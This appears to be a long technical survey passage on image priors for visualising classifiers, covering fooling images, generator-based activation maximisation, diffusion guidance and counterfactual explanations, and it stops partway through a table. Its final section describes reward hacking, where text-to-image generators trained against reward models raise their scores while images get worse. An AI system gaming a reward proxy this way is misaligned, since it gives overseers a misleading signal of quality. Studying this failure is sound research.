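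Fort and Whitaker go further and suggest that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". Their main experiments don't establish this, since they used only CLIP models, some of which worked particularly badly for no obvious reason. CLIP learns to match images with captions, which can require distinguishing many more kinds of scene than ImageNet's 1,000 labels do. By the reasoning of the sofa example, it should therefore learn more about how parts fit together. Fort and Whitaker also show mostly selected pictures and don't count how often a generated animal has the right number of legs.

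To make the images more coherent, Fort and Whitaker also gave a negative weight to "multiple exposure" to prevent superimposed images, and added "cohesive single subject" for national flags. They gave a negative weight to "Optical Character Recognition" too, because CLIP otherwise tended to spell out the description in the picture. Written words are a strong cue for matching an image with its caption, even if the object itself is missing.

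OpenCLIP scored the near-blank images in the dot-by-dot experiments as better matches for their captions than real photographs. Two of the three models Fort and Whitaker used were also versions of OpenCLIP. Models of this kind can therefore contain enough structure to produce a recognisable landscape and still give a higher score to a few hundred coloured dots.

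## Learned image priors: optimising through a generator network

A generator network turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Its weights, trained on photographs, encode regularities that nobody could write down as a penalty, such as how feathers look or where a lampshade sits on a lamp. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used such a network as the image prior for activation maximisation. They fixed the weights of both the generator and the classifier and searched for a code whose image strongly activated a chosen class. They called the method deep generator network activation maximisation, or DGN-AM.

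Nguyen and colleagues' "table lamp" was a single lamp in the centre of the picture, whereas earlier searches tended to scatter pieces of an object across the image. The dog images were less successful, and many showed patches of fur instead of an animal standing on four legs. They attributed this to the training photographs. Only 4% of the Irish terrier photographs showed what they considered a standard view of the whole dog, compared with 49% for the brambling, a small bird.

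### Training the generator

The generator came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, who wanted to know how much of a photograph survives in the deeper layers of a classifier. They took CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and cut it off after fc6, the first of its three fully connected layers. This part of the network, the encoder $E$, describes each photograph $x$ by 4,096 numbers. The generator $G$ receives these numbers and has to rebuild the photograph. Its training loss has three terms:

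$$\lambda_1\lVert G(E(x))-x\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert C(G(E(x)))-C(x)\rVert^2-\lambda_3\log D(G(E(x)))$$

The first term compares the pixels of the rebuilt image with those of the original. Used alone, it produces blurry images, because the code doesn't record exactly where every hair lies and the average of all the possibilities minimises the expected squared error. Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrate the problem with black and white zebra stripes. If a network draws the stripes perfectly but one stripe-width out of place, its pixel error is twice that of a plain grey image.

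The second term compares features instead of pixels. The comparator $C$ is CaffeNet up to its fifth convolutional layer, whose features change little when a detail moves slightly but depend on texture and sharp edges. Many unnatural images have almost the same features as a given photograph, and this weakness also makes fooling images possible. Without the third term, the rebuilt images looked very noisy.

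The third term is adversarial. While the generator trains, a second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator's loss falls as $D$ rates its images as more likely to be real. Generators trained this way are called generative adversarial networks (GANs). With only the pixel and adversarial terms, the images were sharp but often showed objects that were not in the photograph, because any natural-looking picture that roughly matched the blur satisfied both terms.

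The table gives the errors for images rebuilt from fc6 codes, as a percentage of the average distance between two different test images. The first row is for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, which uses a total-variation penalty.

| Method | Pixel error | Feature error |
|---|---|---|
| Search with total variation | 80% | 19% |
| Generator trained on pixels only | 46% | 79% |
| Generator trained with all three terms | 55% | 48% |

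The full generator's images looked the most like photographs, though it was not the best on either measure. The hand-designed prior produced unnatural-looking images that closely matched the features, much as a fooling image matches a label.

### Searching over codes

To produce an image for a class, DGN-AM repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current code through the generator to get an image.
2. Run the image through the classifier and read off the logit of the chosen class.
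3. Backpropagate from the logit to the pixels, and on through the generator to the code.
4. Move the code a small step along this gradient and shrink it slightly.
5. Clip each of the 4,096 numbers to its permitted range.

The search starts from a random code and aims to maximise

$$l_c(G(h))-0.005\,\lVert h\rVert$$

where $h$ is the code. The second term is an L2 penalty on large codes. For the clipping, Nguyen and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the encoder and measured how much each number varied. They then kept each number between zero and three standard deviations. The lower limit is zero because fc6 uses ReLUs, which never produce negative values. The clipping improved the images substantially, so the generator alone was not a sufficient prior.

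The researchers tried random combinations of penalty weight, step size and number of steps, and chose the one that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated a unit.

The chain rule shows how the generator changes the search. Let $g$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. Ordinary gradient ascent changes the image by $\epsilon g$. A step in the code changes it by approximately

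$$\Delta x\approx\epsilon\,JJ^{\top}g$$

Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ removes any part of the gradient that the generator can't produce through small changes to the code, which probably includes most pixel-level noise. The image has 154,587 pixel values, but at any moment it can move in at most 4,096 independent directions. Each direction changes many pixels together, for instance by enlarging a flower or darkening the whole background.

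### Whole objects or repeated fragments

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained to invert four layers of CaffeNet. Codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers typically produced highly repetitive fragments. Codes from the fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, produced much more coherent objects, and fc6 gave the best images.

This result is surprising at first, because convolutional codes are better for rebuilding photographs. With all three loss terms, Dosovitskiy and Brox measured a pixel error of 43% from the fifth layer, compared with 55% from fc6. But a code taken from a photograph already describes a sensible arrangement, while in activation maximisation the search also has to create the arrangement.

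Each number in a convolutional code describes one small region of the image. The search can increase the feature for a bird's head in two neighbouring regions independently, and the generator will then draw a head in each. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of choosing whether a picture contains one robin or four. An fc6 unit receives input from every region, so the fc6 code can represent the number, size and position of objects directly. Changing this code can move or enlarge a whole bird.

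They also suggest that convolutional codes are harder to search because they are longer. Length may matter for the third layer, but it is a weaker explanation for the fifth, whose pooled code has 9,216 numbers, only about twice as many as fc6.

The fc6 layer belongs to a classifier trained on labels, so training on labels can evidently preserve information about layout deep inside a network. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered some information about an object's colour and position even from the 1,000 class probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the output units themselves capture a great deal of global structure, contrary to their explanation of the fooling images two years earlier. However, the generator had also been trained on images of whole objects and might have supplied the structure. Nguyen and colleagues tested this possibility with classifiers trained on scrambled and recoloured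 photographs.

### Other datasets and architectures

A useful image prior should work for classifiers other than the one that supplied its codes. Nguyen and colleagues first tested the generator, without retraining it, on an AlexNet with the same architecture but trained on MIT Places, a collection of 2.5 million photographs of 205 types of place. The images were about as clear as those for ImageNet, even though the generator had never trained on categories such as ballrooms and jail cells.

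The results were less sharp for a network that classifies 101 human activities from video frames. This network was a heavily modified CaffeNet, and its training images focused on people in action, so either difference could explain this.

Image quality fell further when the architecture changed. The 22-layer GoogLeNet gave worse images than CaffeNet, and a 50-layer ResNet gave the worst of the three, although all three were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The ResNet was also the most accurate, with the correct label among its top five for 93.3% of test images. A poor image is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned little about an object.

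Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The generator may work better with networks whose internal features resemble CaffeNet's, because it was trained on CaffeNet's codes with a feature loss that also used CaffeNet, or gradients may degrade as they pass through a deeper network. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the networks that differed more from CaffeNet were also deeper.

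The generator also worked for many hidden units, though it drew the faces of people and animals poorly. Earlier research had identified one unit in the Places network as a detector of television screens, but it turned out to respond to people on television too.

Neuroscientists have applied the method to living brains. A brain supplies no gradients, so *XDream* uses an evolutionary search to find images that excite visual neurons. Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey describes an experiment in which some of the images that excited a macaque's neurons resembled monkeys and the human nurses the animal often met. *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* estimates fc6 codes from human brain scans and feeds them to the same generator.

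Some recent methods, such as *DEXTER*, search for a text prompt from which a diffusion model generates the image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that the prompt loses information. The loss is small for class outputs, whose labels are already words, but it can make the method ineffective for units inside the network. An fc6 code can represent colours and textures that are hard to describe in words.

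### Nearly identical images

DGN-AM's main weakness is that its images of a given class look much alike. Most of its images of the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, were close-ups of a single plant against a green background. One image might show two flowers and another three, or the angle might change slightly. The generated images resembled the nine training photographs that activated the "cardoon" unit most, while photographs picked at random from the class varied much more.

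This happens because DGN-AM looks for a code with the highest possible score, and searches from different starting codes tend to end at the same peak. A model of $p(x\mid y)$ should instead produce the different kinds of cardoon photograph in proportion to how common they are.

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (PPGN), Nguyen and colleagues therefore sampled codes instead of maximising a score. The generator always produces the same image from a given code, so they could apply the three-part update to the code $h$ rather than the pixels and replace the prior $p(x)$ with $p(h)$.

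DGN-AM's L2 penalty on codes acts as a Gaussian prior, just as an L2 penalty on pixels does. This prior describes the codes of real photographs only crudely, because it treats the 4,096 numbers in each code as independent. The new method gets a better estimate of $\nabla_h\log p(h)$ from a denoising network.

### From a denoiser to the score

The link between removing noise and the score can be derived in a few lines. Take an image $x$ from the distribution $p(x)$ and add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel to get a noisy image $\tilde x$. The density of noisy images is

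$$q(\tilde x)=\int p(x)\,\mathcal N(\tilde x;\,x,\sigma^2 I)\,dx$$

The gradient of a Gaussian density with respect to $\tilde x$ is the density itself multiplied by $(x-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\nabla q(\tilde x)=\int p(x)\,\mathcal N(\tilde x;\,x,\sigma^2 I)\,\frac{x-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}\,dx$$

Dividing both sides by $q(\tilde x)$ turns the left side into the gradient of $\log q$. On the right, it turns the weights into $p(x\mid\tilde x)$, the probability of each clean image given the noisy one. The integral then becomes an average over clean images:

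$$\nabla\log q(\tilde x)=\frac{\mathbb E[x\mid\tilde x]-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}$$

A denoiser $R$ with the lowest possible mean squared error returns exactly this average, so

$$\nabla\log q(\tilde x)=\frac{R(\tilde x)-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}$$

The denoiser's correction thus points in the direction that makes the image more probable. *Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) traces this result to a 1961 paper by Miyasawa. The result holds at any noise level but describes the density of *noisy* images, as *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) stresses. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) proved that the correction becomes proportional to the score of the clean images as the noise shrinks to zero.

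Suppose each image is a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true score at $x=2$ is −2. The best denoiser divides its input by $1+\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$ it returns 1.980, and the formula gives −1.98, which is almost right. With $\sigma=1$ it returns 1, and the formula gives −1, because the larger noise flattens the distribution. The denoiser here only shrinks its input, so L2 decay can be seen as the denoiser for Gaussian images.

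If $\sigma$ is very small, the denoiser trains only on inputs close to real images and may behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Alain and Bengio trained small denoisers on points along a spiral. Near the spiral, the denoisers' corrections pointed towards it, but some denoisers had false peaks of probability further away. A search that starts from a random image or code can run into such regions.

A small correction doesn't always mean that an image is plausible. Halfway between two arms of the spiral, the pulls towards each arm cancelled out, so the correction was close to zero even though there were no data there.

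### Four learned priors

Nguyen and colleagues tried four versions of the new method and judged them by eye.

| Version | How it estimates the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | A denoiser for pixels | Images become blurry and hardly change over hundreds of steps |
| PPGN-h | A separate denoiser for codes | Faster changes than PPGN-x, but images much like DGN-AM's |
| Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder together, trained with noise | Much more varied and better images |
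| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder together, trained without noise | The best images, with slightly slower changes |

The denoiser in PPGN-h was a fully connected network that squeezed each code from 4,096 numbers to 500 and expanded it again. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it modelled the codes poorly because nothing guided it towards codes that correspond to realistic images. For the joint version, they therefore routed the denoising through an image. The generator draws a picture from the code, and the encoder converts the picture back into a code:

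$$R(h)=E(G(h))$$

If no photograph would produce a code, the generator still outputs an image, and the encoder returns that image's code. The difference $R(h)-h$ then moves the search towards the codes of images the generator can produce. To make $R$ a proper denoiser, the researchers added noise to the pixels, the fc6 code and the fifth-layer features during training. They also added a fourth loss term for reconstructing the code.

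Nguyen and colleagues then removed the noise and the fourth term to see which parts mattered, and the images improved. The derivation no longer applies without noise in training, so the most successful version has the weakest theoretical basis. They report that the loop still behaved much like a denoiser. When they disturbed a photograph's code by up to 20% of the mean activation, the generator produced almost the same image. Dosovitskiy and Brox had similarly found that images changed little when they encoded and rebuilt them several times.

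The noiseless version uses the same kind of generator as DGN-AM, so comparing them isolates the effect of the learned prior on codes. A search for "planetarium" stayed on one building without the prior, but moved from one planetarium to another when the prior was given a small weight $\epsilon_1$.

The weights also show how far these searches depart from Bayes' rule. PPGN-h was trained with $\sigma=1$, so $R(h)-h$ is the estimate of the score, and Bayes' rule would give it the same weight as the class term. The researchers instead gave it a weight of 0.00001 and the class term a weight of 1, which makes the class term 100,000 times as strong, relative to the prior, as the rule prescribes. For PPGN-x, after allowing for its larger $\sigma$ of 25.6, the factor is about 150. In the noiseless version, the random noise added at each step was $10^{-17}$, which is effectively none. The method can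 produce varied pictures, but different kinds of picture needn't appear in the same proportions as in $p(x\mid y)$.

In *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, Li et al. (2019) addressed the problem of near-identical images from BigGAN, a later generator that takes a class as well as a random code. They kept the generator fixed and adjusted the vector that represents the class until a classifier recognised the images generated from a whole batch of random codes. In one example, the background of a daisy changed from green grass to brown soil.

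### How good were the images?

The supplement to the PPGN paper compares the noiseless joint version with real photographs and with AC-GAN, a generator from 2016 that also draws images of a requested class. It uses four measures:

- *Inception accuracy* is the share of images that a separate classifier, Google's Inception network, assigns to the intended class.
- The *Inception score* is higher when this classifier labels individual images confidently and the whole set covers many labels.
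- *MS-SSIM* measures how similar pairs of images within a class are, so lower values mean more variety.
- *Varied classes* is the number of classes, out of 1,000, that are more varied than the least varied class in ImageNet.

| Images | Size in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 |
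| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not given | not given | 847 |

The Inception network recognised PPGN's images more than five times as often as AC-GAN's images of the same size, though fewer of PPGN's classes passed the test for variety. PPGN's images fell well short of real photographs on every measure.

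Inception accuracy depends on a classifier, so a high value could in principle come from fooling images. However, the class term used AlexNet, and GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, had given evolved fooling images the same label as AlexNet only about a fifth of the time. The much higher Inception accuracy here suggests that the pictures contain features that do not depend on AlexNet's peculiarities, but it doesn't show that anatomical details, such as the number of legs, are correct.

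Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction losses help to explain their generator's advantage over others. An ordinary GAN can do well against its discriminator while leaving out whole kinds of image. Their generator is trained to rebuild each training photograph from its code, so ignoring the difficult ones increases its loss.

Using fc6 codes also had a drawback. The researchers masked a 100-by-100-pixel square in real photographs and had the method fill it in. It often drew the right object, such as the missing part of a bird, but the edges didn't match the surrounding picture well. This is consistent with the view that fc6 mainly records an object's overall structure and loses local detail. Adding a penalty for mismatched pixels improved the match.

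### Fooling images from a captioning network

The method is called "plug and play" because the class term can come from any network. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with LRCN, a network that writes captions, and searched for images that it would give a chosen caption. They got reasonable pictures for many captions, and the images changed appropriately when the caption changed from a red car to a blue one. The images were worse than those generated for classes, and the search failed to produce good images of people or giraffes. It also produced fooling images that scored highly for the caption.

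The same generator produced hotel rooms for the Places network, so the lack of a giraffe category in its training set can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gradients for the 10 to 15 words in a caption may conflict or may weaken as they pass through two networks, and that LRCN is easy to fool. LRCN also receives an image only as AlexNet's class probabilities, so it has very little information to distinguish a giraffe from a pattern that produces similar probabilities.

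The generator can still produce fooling images, because it was trained only on codes that the encoder computed from photographs, and the search can leave that set. Clipping doesn't prevent this, since it limits each number in the code separately and not their combinations. Even if each of the 4,096 numbers could only be high or low, there would be $2^{4096}$ possible codes, while ImageNet's training photographs supply about $2^{20}$. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a study of macaque neurons that used the same type of generator, notes that codes outside the training set can produce images that resemble no object.

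The learned prior on codes should help keep the search near realistic images, but Nguyen and colleagues gave it a very small weight because a large weight makes the images generic.

Even a perfect image prior would not stop a captioning network from describing objects that are absent from an image. When researchers used DGN-AM with LRCN and the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", they obtained pictures of branches and trees without any birds. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that they then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and LRCN still described a bird.

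Bare branches are common in photographs, so $p(x)$ does not favour adding a bird. The class term could favour it, but only if the captioning network distinguished branches with birds from branches without them.

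## Diffusion models steered by a classifier

A denoiser trained at a single noise level, like those Nguyen and colleagues tried for pixels and codes, can give bad corrections to an image that is still far from any photograph. Diffusion models avoid this by learning to denoise at many noise levels.

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained on photographs with noise ranging from faint grain to almost pure static. Training mixes a photograph $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions at noise level $t$. The network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over a few hundred steps. The broad composition forms first and the detail later. At every step, including the first, the network's input resembles images it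 was trained on.

A diffusion model's predicted noise also gives the gradient of $\log p(x_t)$, through the identity that links denoising to the score, so the model can serve as the image prior in the three-part update.

### One step of classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, combined this prior with a classifier. At every noise level, their method follows

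$$\nabla\log p(x_t)+s\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The scale $s$ sets the strength of the class term. Each step has four parts:

1. The diffusion model takes the current image and returns a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for a slightly less noisy one.
2. The classifier takes the same image and noise level, and backpropagation gives the gradient $g$ of the label's log-probability with respect to the pixels.
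3. The program shifts the mean to $\mu+s\Sigma g$.
4. It draws the next image at random from a Gaussian with this new mean and the variance $\Sigma$.

The shift follows from Bayes' rule if $\log p(y\mid x)$ is approximately linear over such a short distance, because multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its centre. Suppose a pixel has a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 3. With $s=1$, the classifier moves the mean by 0.03, much less than the noise's standard deviation of 0.1, and with $s=10$ it moves the mean by 0.3.

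The classifier has to work on very noisy images, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained one on ImageNet photographs with the same kinds of noise used to train the diffusion model. Its architecture was the first half of a network like the diffusion model's.

### Raising the scale

Bayes' rule implies $s=1$. With an unconditional diffusion model, which receives no labels, the classifier gave images generated at this setting a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but the images didn't look like that class. At $s=10$ the probability rose to nearly 100%, and most of the pictures requested as Pembroke Welsh corgis looked like corgis.

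A scale of $s$ amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$. If the classifier assigns probabilities of 90% and 60% to two equally plausible images, the method favours the first by a factor of 1.5 when $s=1$ and about 58 when $s=10$.

Dhariwal and Nichol also guided a conditional diffusion model, which takes the class label as input and so already represents $p(x\mid y)$. The table gives their results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features that the Inception network computes for generated and real images, and is lower when the two sets are more alike. Spatial FID uses features that retain information about position. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

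| Diffusion model | Scale | FID | Spatial FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.2 | 6.4 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.9 | 6.0 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
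| Conditional | 10 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

If all the networks were perfect, the second and fourth rows would be the same, since $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)$. But the unconditional model with a classifier had an FID of 33.0, while the model that learned $p(x\mid y)$ directly had 10.9. Training the generator on labels evidently provided much more information about what each class looks like than the classifier's gradients did.

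Guidance makes individual images more convincing but reduces variety. In the conditional model, precision rose from 0.69 to 0.88 as recall fell from 0.63 to 0.32. FID depends on both, so it was best at the middle setting. Spatial FID got much worse at $s=10$ for both models. It improves when layouts are coherent but also worsens when images lack variety, so we can't tell from it whether strong guidance damaged the animals' anatomy.

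At moderate scales, the model still generated views that BigGAN left out. Its tench images included fish that nobody was holding, although the angler's fingers were a strong cue for this class in BagNets.

The larger class term doesn't produce fooling images because the density term still limits the search. In the earlier example with two normally distributed classes, following the classifier alone would increase $x$ forever. Maximising $p(x\mid +)\,p(+\mid x)^{10}$ instead moves the peak only from 1 to about 1.7, because beyond that point the density of the positive class falls faster than the classifier's term can rise.

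Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could increase the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. But Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, questioned the measurements. FID and the Inception score both rely on a classifier, so following another classifier's gradients might improve these scores by exploiting weaknesses that the two classifiers share.

### What goes wrong with an ordinary classifier

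*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared two classifiers trained to recognise women in small photographs of celebrities' faces, one using clean images and the other using noisy ones. The accuracy of the classifier trained on clean images fell to chance before the noise reached a quarter of the diffusion model's 400 levels. Its gradients also changed abruptly between neighbouring levels. Guidance with these gradients distorted the image so much that the diffusion model could not correct it, and the process produced no usable samples.

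One remedy is to let the classifier judge an estimate of the finished image. The diffusion model has already predicted the noise, so a program can subtract it in one go:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This restored most of the accuracy, but it requires more memory because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model. The gradients also remained less stable than those of the noise-trained classifier, so Vaeth and colleagues averaged them over time, keeping 99% of the previous direction at each step and adding 1% of the new one. With both changes, the ordinary classifier gave an FID of 13.9 relative to real images of women, slightly better than the noise-trained one.

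A second test used a model trained on three kinds of ball to generate pictures of baseballs. With guidance, the classifier recognised 91% of the pictures as baseballs, up from 30% without it. The same classifier had steered the images, so this increase alone can't rule out that they merely fooled it. The FID relative to real pictures of baseballs, which is better evidence, fell from 155 to 19.

Even a classifier that can handle noisy images may guide a diffusion model poorly. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes how an off-the-shelf classifier can assign the target class a probability close to 1 too early in sampling. The gradient of its log-probability then vanishes, and the diffusion model completes the image with hardly any guidance.

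Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, identified a more basic problem. Training rewards a classifier for accurate probabilities, but guidance uses the *slope* of their logarithm, which can be badly wrong even when the probabilities are almost right everywhere. Suppose a classifier's log-probability differs from the true one by $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$. The error never exceeds 0.001, but the error in the slope reaches 10. Sahu and colleagues constructed a series of such classifiers whose probabilities approached the correct ones while the guidance error grew without limit.

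They also proved that this can't happen if the classifier is smooth enough. If its average error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, is about $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared error of the guidance is at most about $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Halving this bound therefore requires reducing the classifier's error to a quarter. This is a reason to choose classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) took a related approach, using a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Human raters clearly preferred the resulting images to those made with the kind of classifier Dhariwal and Nichol used.

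### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans removed the separate classifier altogether. They trained one diffusion model on labelled images but randomly dropped the label some of the time, typically for 10% or 20% of the examples. The network could then estimate both the score of images in a class and the score of images in general. Bayes' rule gives the gradient of a classifier as the difference between them:

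$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)-\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

Classifier-free guidance adds $w$ times this difference to the conditional score:

$$(1+w)\,\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)-w\,\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

With exact scores, this equals $\nabla\log p(x_t)+(1+w)\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$, the familiar decomposition with a class weight of $1+w$. In practice the two scores are estimates, and their difference need not be the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans point out that the method therefore can't be a gradient-based attack on a classifier.

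It still produced the same trade-off. The table gives their results for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps.

| $w$ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

The best FID with classifier-free guidance was lower than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol achieved at this size. However, the method runs the diffusion model twice per step, and with half as many steps its FID was 3.02, slightly worse than theirs. The result largely resolves the doubt about the measurements, since guidance can improve both without a classifier's gradients.

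The last row shows that a generator's Inception score can be too high. In the evaluation of the plug-and-play method, real photographs at twice the width scored 210. A score of 421 means that the generated images were unusually easy to classify, and judged by FID they were less like real photographs as a group. Many of the strongly guided images also had oversaturated colours. The minus sign in the formula helps to explain this, because it makes guidance favour images that are improbable in general, as a search that maximises only the class probability does. Here, though, the conditional score limits the effect.

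*Generative Models* (2026) reports that classifier-free guidance gives significantly better images in practice. It explains that a classifier may ignore most of an image, whereas $p(x\mid y)$ has to account for its full structure. But with perfect networks, the guidance term would be identical in both methods. In the example with only jaguars and lions, the conditional and unconditional scores would both push towards legs, so this push would cancel out in their difference and come only from the conditional score that the difference is added to. With real networks, classifier-free guidance has a second advantage, because training a denoiser fits the score itself, while a classifier learns probabilities whose gradients may be wrong.

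Text-to-image models commonly use classifier-free guidance, with a caption in place of the class. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains that an empty caption is used to get the unconditional score, and that a separate classifier with a fixed list of classes could not represent a complicated scene. Separate classifiers are still useful for adding a condition without retraining the diffusion model. Vaeth and colleagues mention protein and molecular design as examples.

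### Diffusion models in feature visualisation

Researchers who want to know what an existing classifier has learned can use a diffusion model as the image prior and the classifier as the class term. They can't replace the classifier with classifier-free guidance, because the classifier is what they are studying. *Diffexplainer* (2024) and *DEXTER* both search for a prompt, and *DEXTER* does so with Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes EnergyDPS to avoid losing information in the prompt.

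For the class "ostrich", *Diffexplainer* produced an image that emphasised the bird's legs, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' generator method had drawn whole ostriches. *Diffexplainer* takes this as a sign of what the classifier focuses on. This at least hints that a classifier can learn something about legs when they help distinguish a class, as an ostrich's do. But this is a single picture, and the diffusion model would draw realistic legs whatever the classifier had learned about them.

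*DiG-IN* (2023) can also start from a real photograph and edit it to raise or lower the activation of one unit in the classifier's last layer before the class scores. The study applied this to units suspected of responding to the background instead of the object. Two versions of the same photograph are easier to interpret than a picture generated from scratch, because comparing them shows what changes with the unit's activation.

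### Counterfactual images

The same approach can explain a classifier's decision about a particular photograph by generating a counterfactual image. This is a version of the photograph with small, realistic and visible changes that lead the classifier to assign it to another class. Without an image prior, searching for such an image would usually produce an adversarial example instead.

*FiRe* (2026) describes how several methods use diffusion models to prevent this. DiME guides the denoising with gradients for the new class. FastDiME saves time by estimating the finished image in one step, though errors in this estimate can make the gradients unstable. ACE starts from an adversarial search and uses the diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), ACE filters the classifier's gradients by adding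 noise to the image and then removing it.

That study also shows how counterfactuals can reveal the cues a classifier uses. Its method changed a classifier's answer from "blond" to "non-blond" either by darkening a person's hair or by adding a beard. Having a beard doesn't determine hair colour, but it can serve as a discriminative cue if few of the people labelled blond in the training photographs have one.

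*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes the usual measures. The flip ratio is the share of images whose predicted class changes as intended. FID measures realism, but an edited photograph shares most of its pixels with the original, so comparing the two sets overstates realism. Researchers therefore often split the photographs in half and compare the edited images from one half with the originals from the other.

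*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that steering too strongly can distort an image. As the older method it tested approached a flip ratio of 100%, a version of FID rose above 24, and adding a smile gave some people glowing teeth. Visible teeth are a strong cue for a smile, and the search exaggerated them. The study's own concept-based method kept the faces photorealistic at high strength.

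A high flip ratio doesn't show that changes are meaningful, because adversarial changes also flip the classifier's answer. *CounterFlow* (2026), for instance, uses the same frozen classifier to generate its images and to measure success, so the evidence that its changes are meaningful has to come from other measures. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), which studies networks that predict a number instead of a class, trains a second network with the same architecture and tests whether that network's prediction changes in the same way. This check catches changes that exploit one network's peculiarities, but two networks with the same architecture and training data can both rely on the same feature, such as beards.

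### Over-optimised reward models

Developers also train image generators to score highly on a reward model, a network that rates images for qualities such as attractiveness or agreement with the prompt. If they optimise the generator hard enough, its scores can keep rising while people judge the images to be worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) calls this reward hacking. It is the same failure as a fooling image, except that the optimisation changes the generator's weights instead of an image's pixels.

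In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) measured this in Janus-Pro, which generates images from discrete tokens rather than by diffusion. They trained copies of it for about 3,000 steps with different rewards. One reward was HPS, a version of CLIP adjusted to predict which images people prefer. Another was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.

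Each copy improved mainly on measures related to its own reward. Training with HPS made the colours vivid and unrealistic and the images less faithful to the prompt, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training with the detector produced simple, less attractive images with the objects in the middle.

With every reward, the images also contained structural errors such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers could detect such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for the same prompt, with errors of this kind in only one of the two images.

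| Scorer | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
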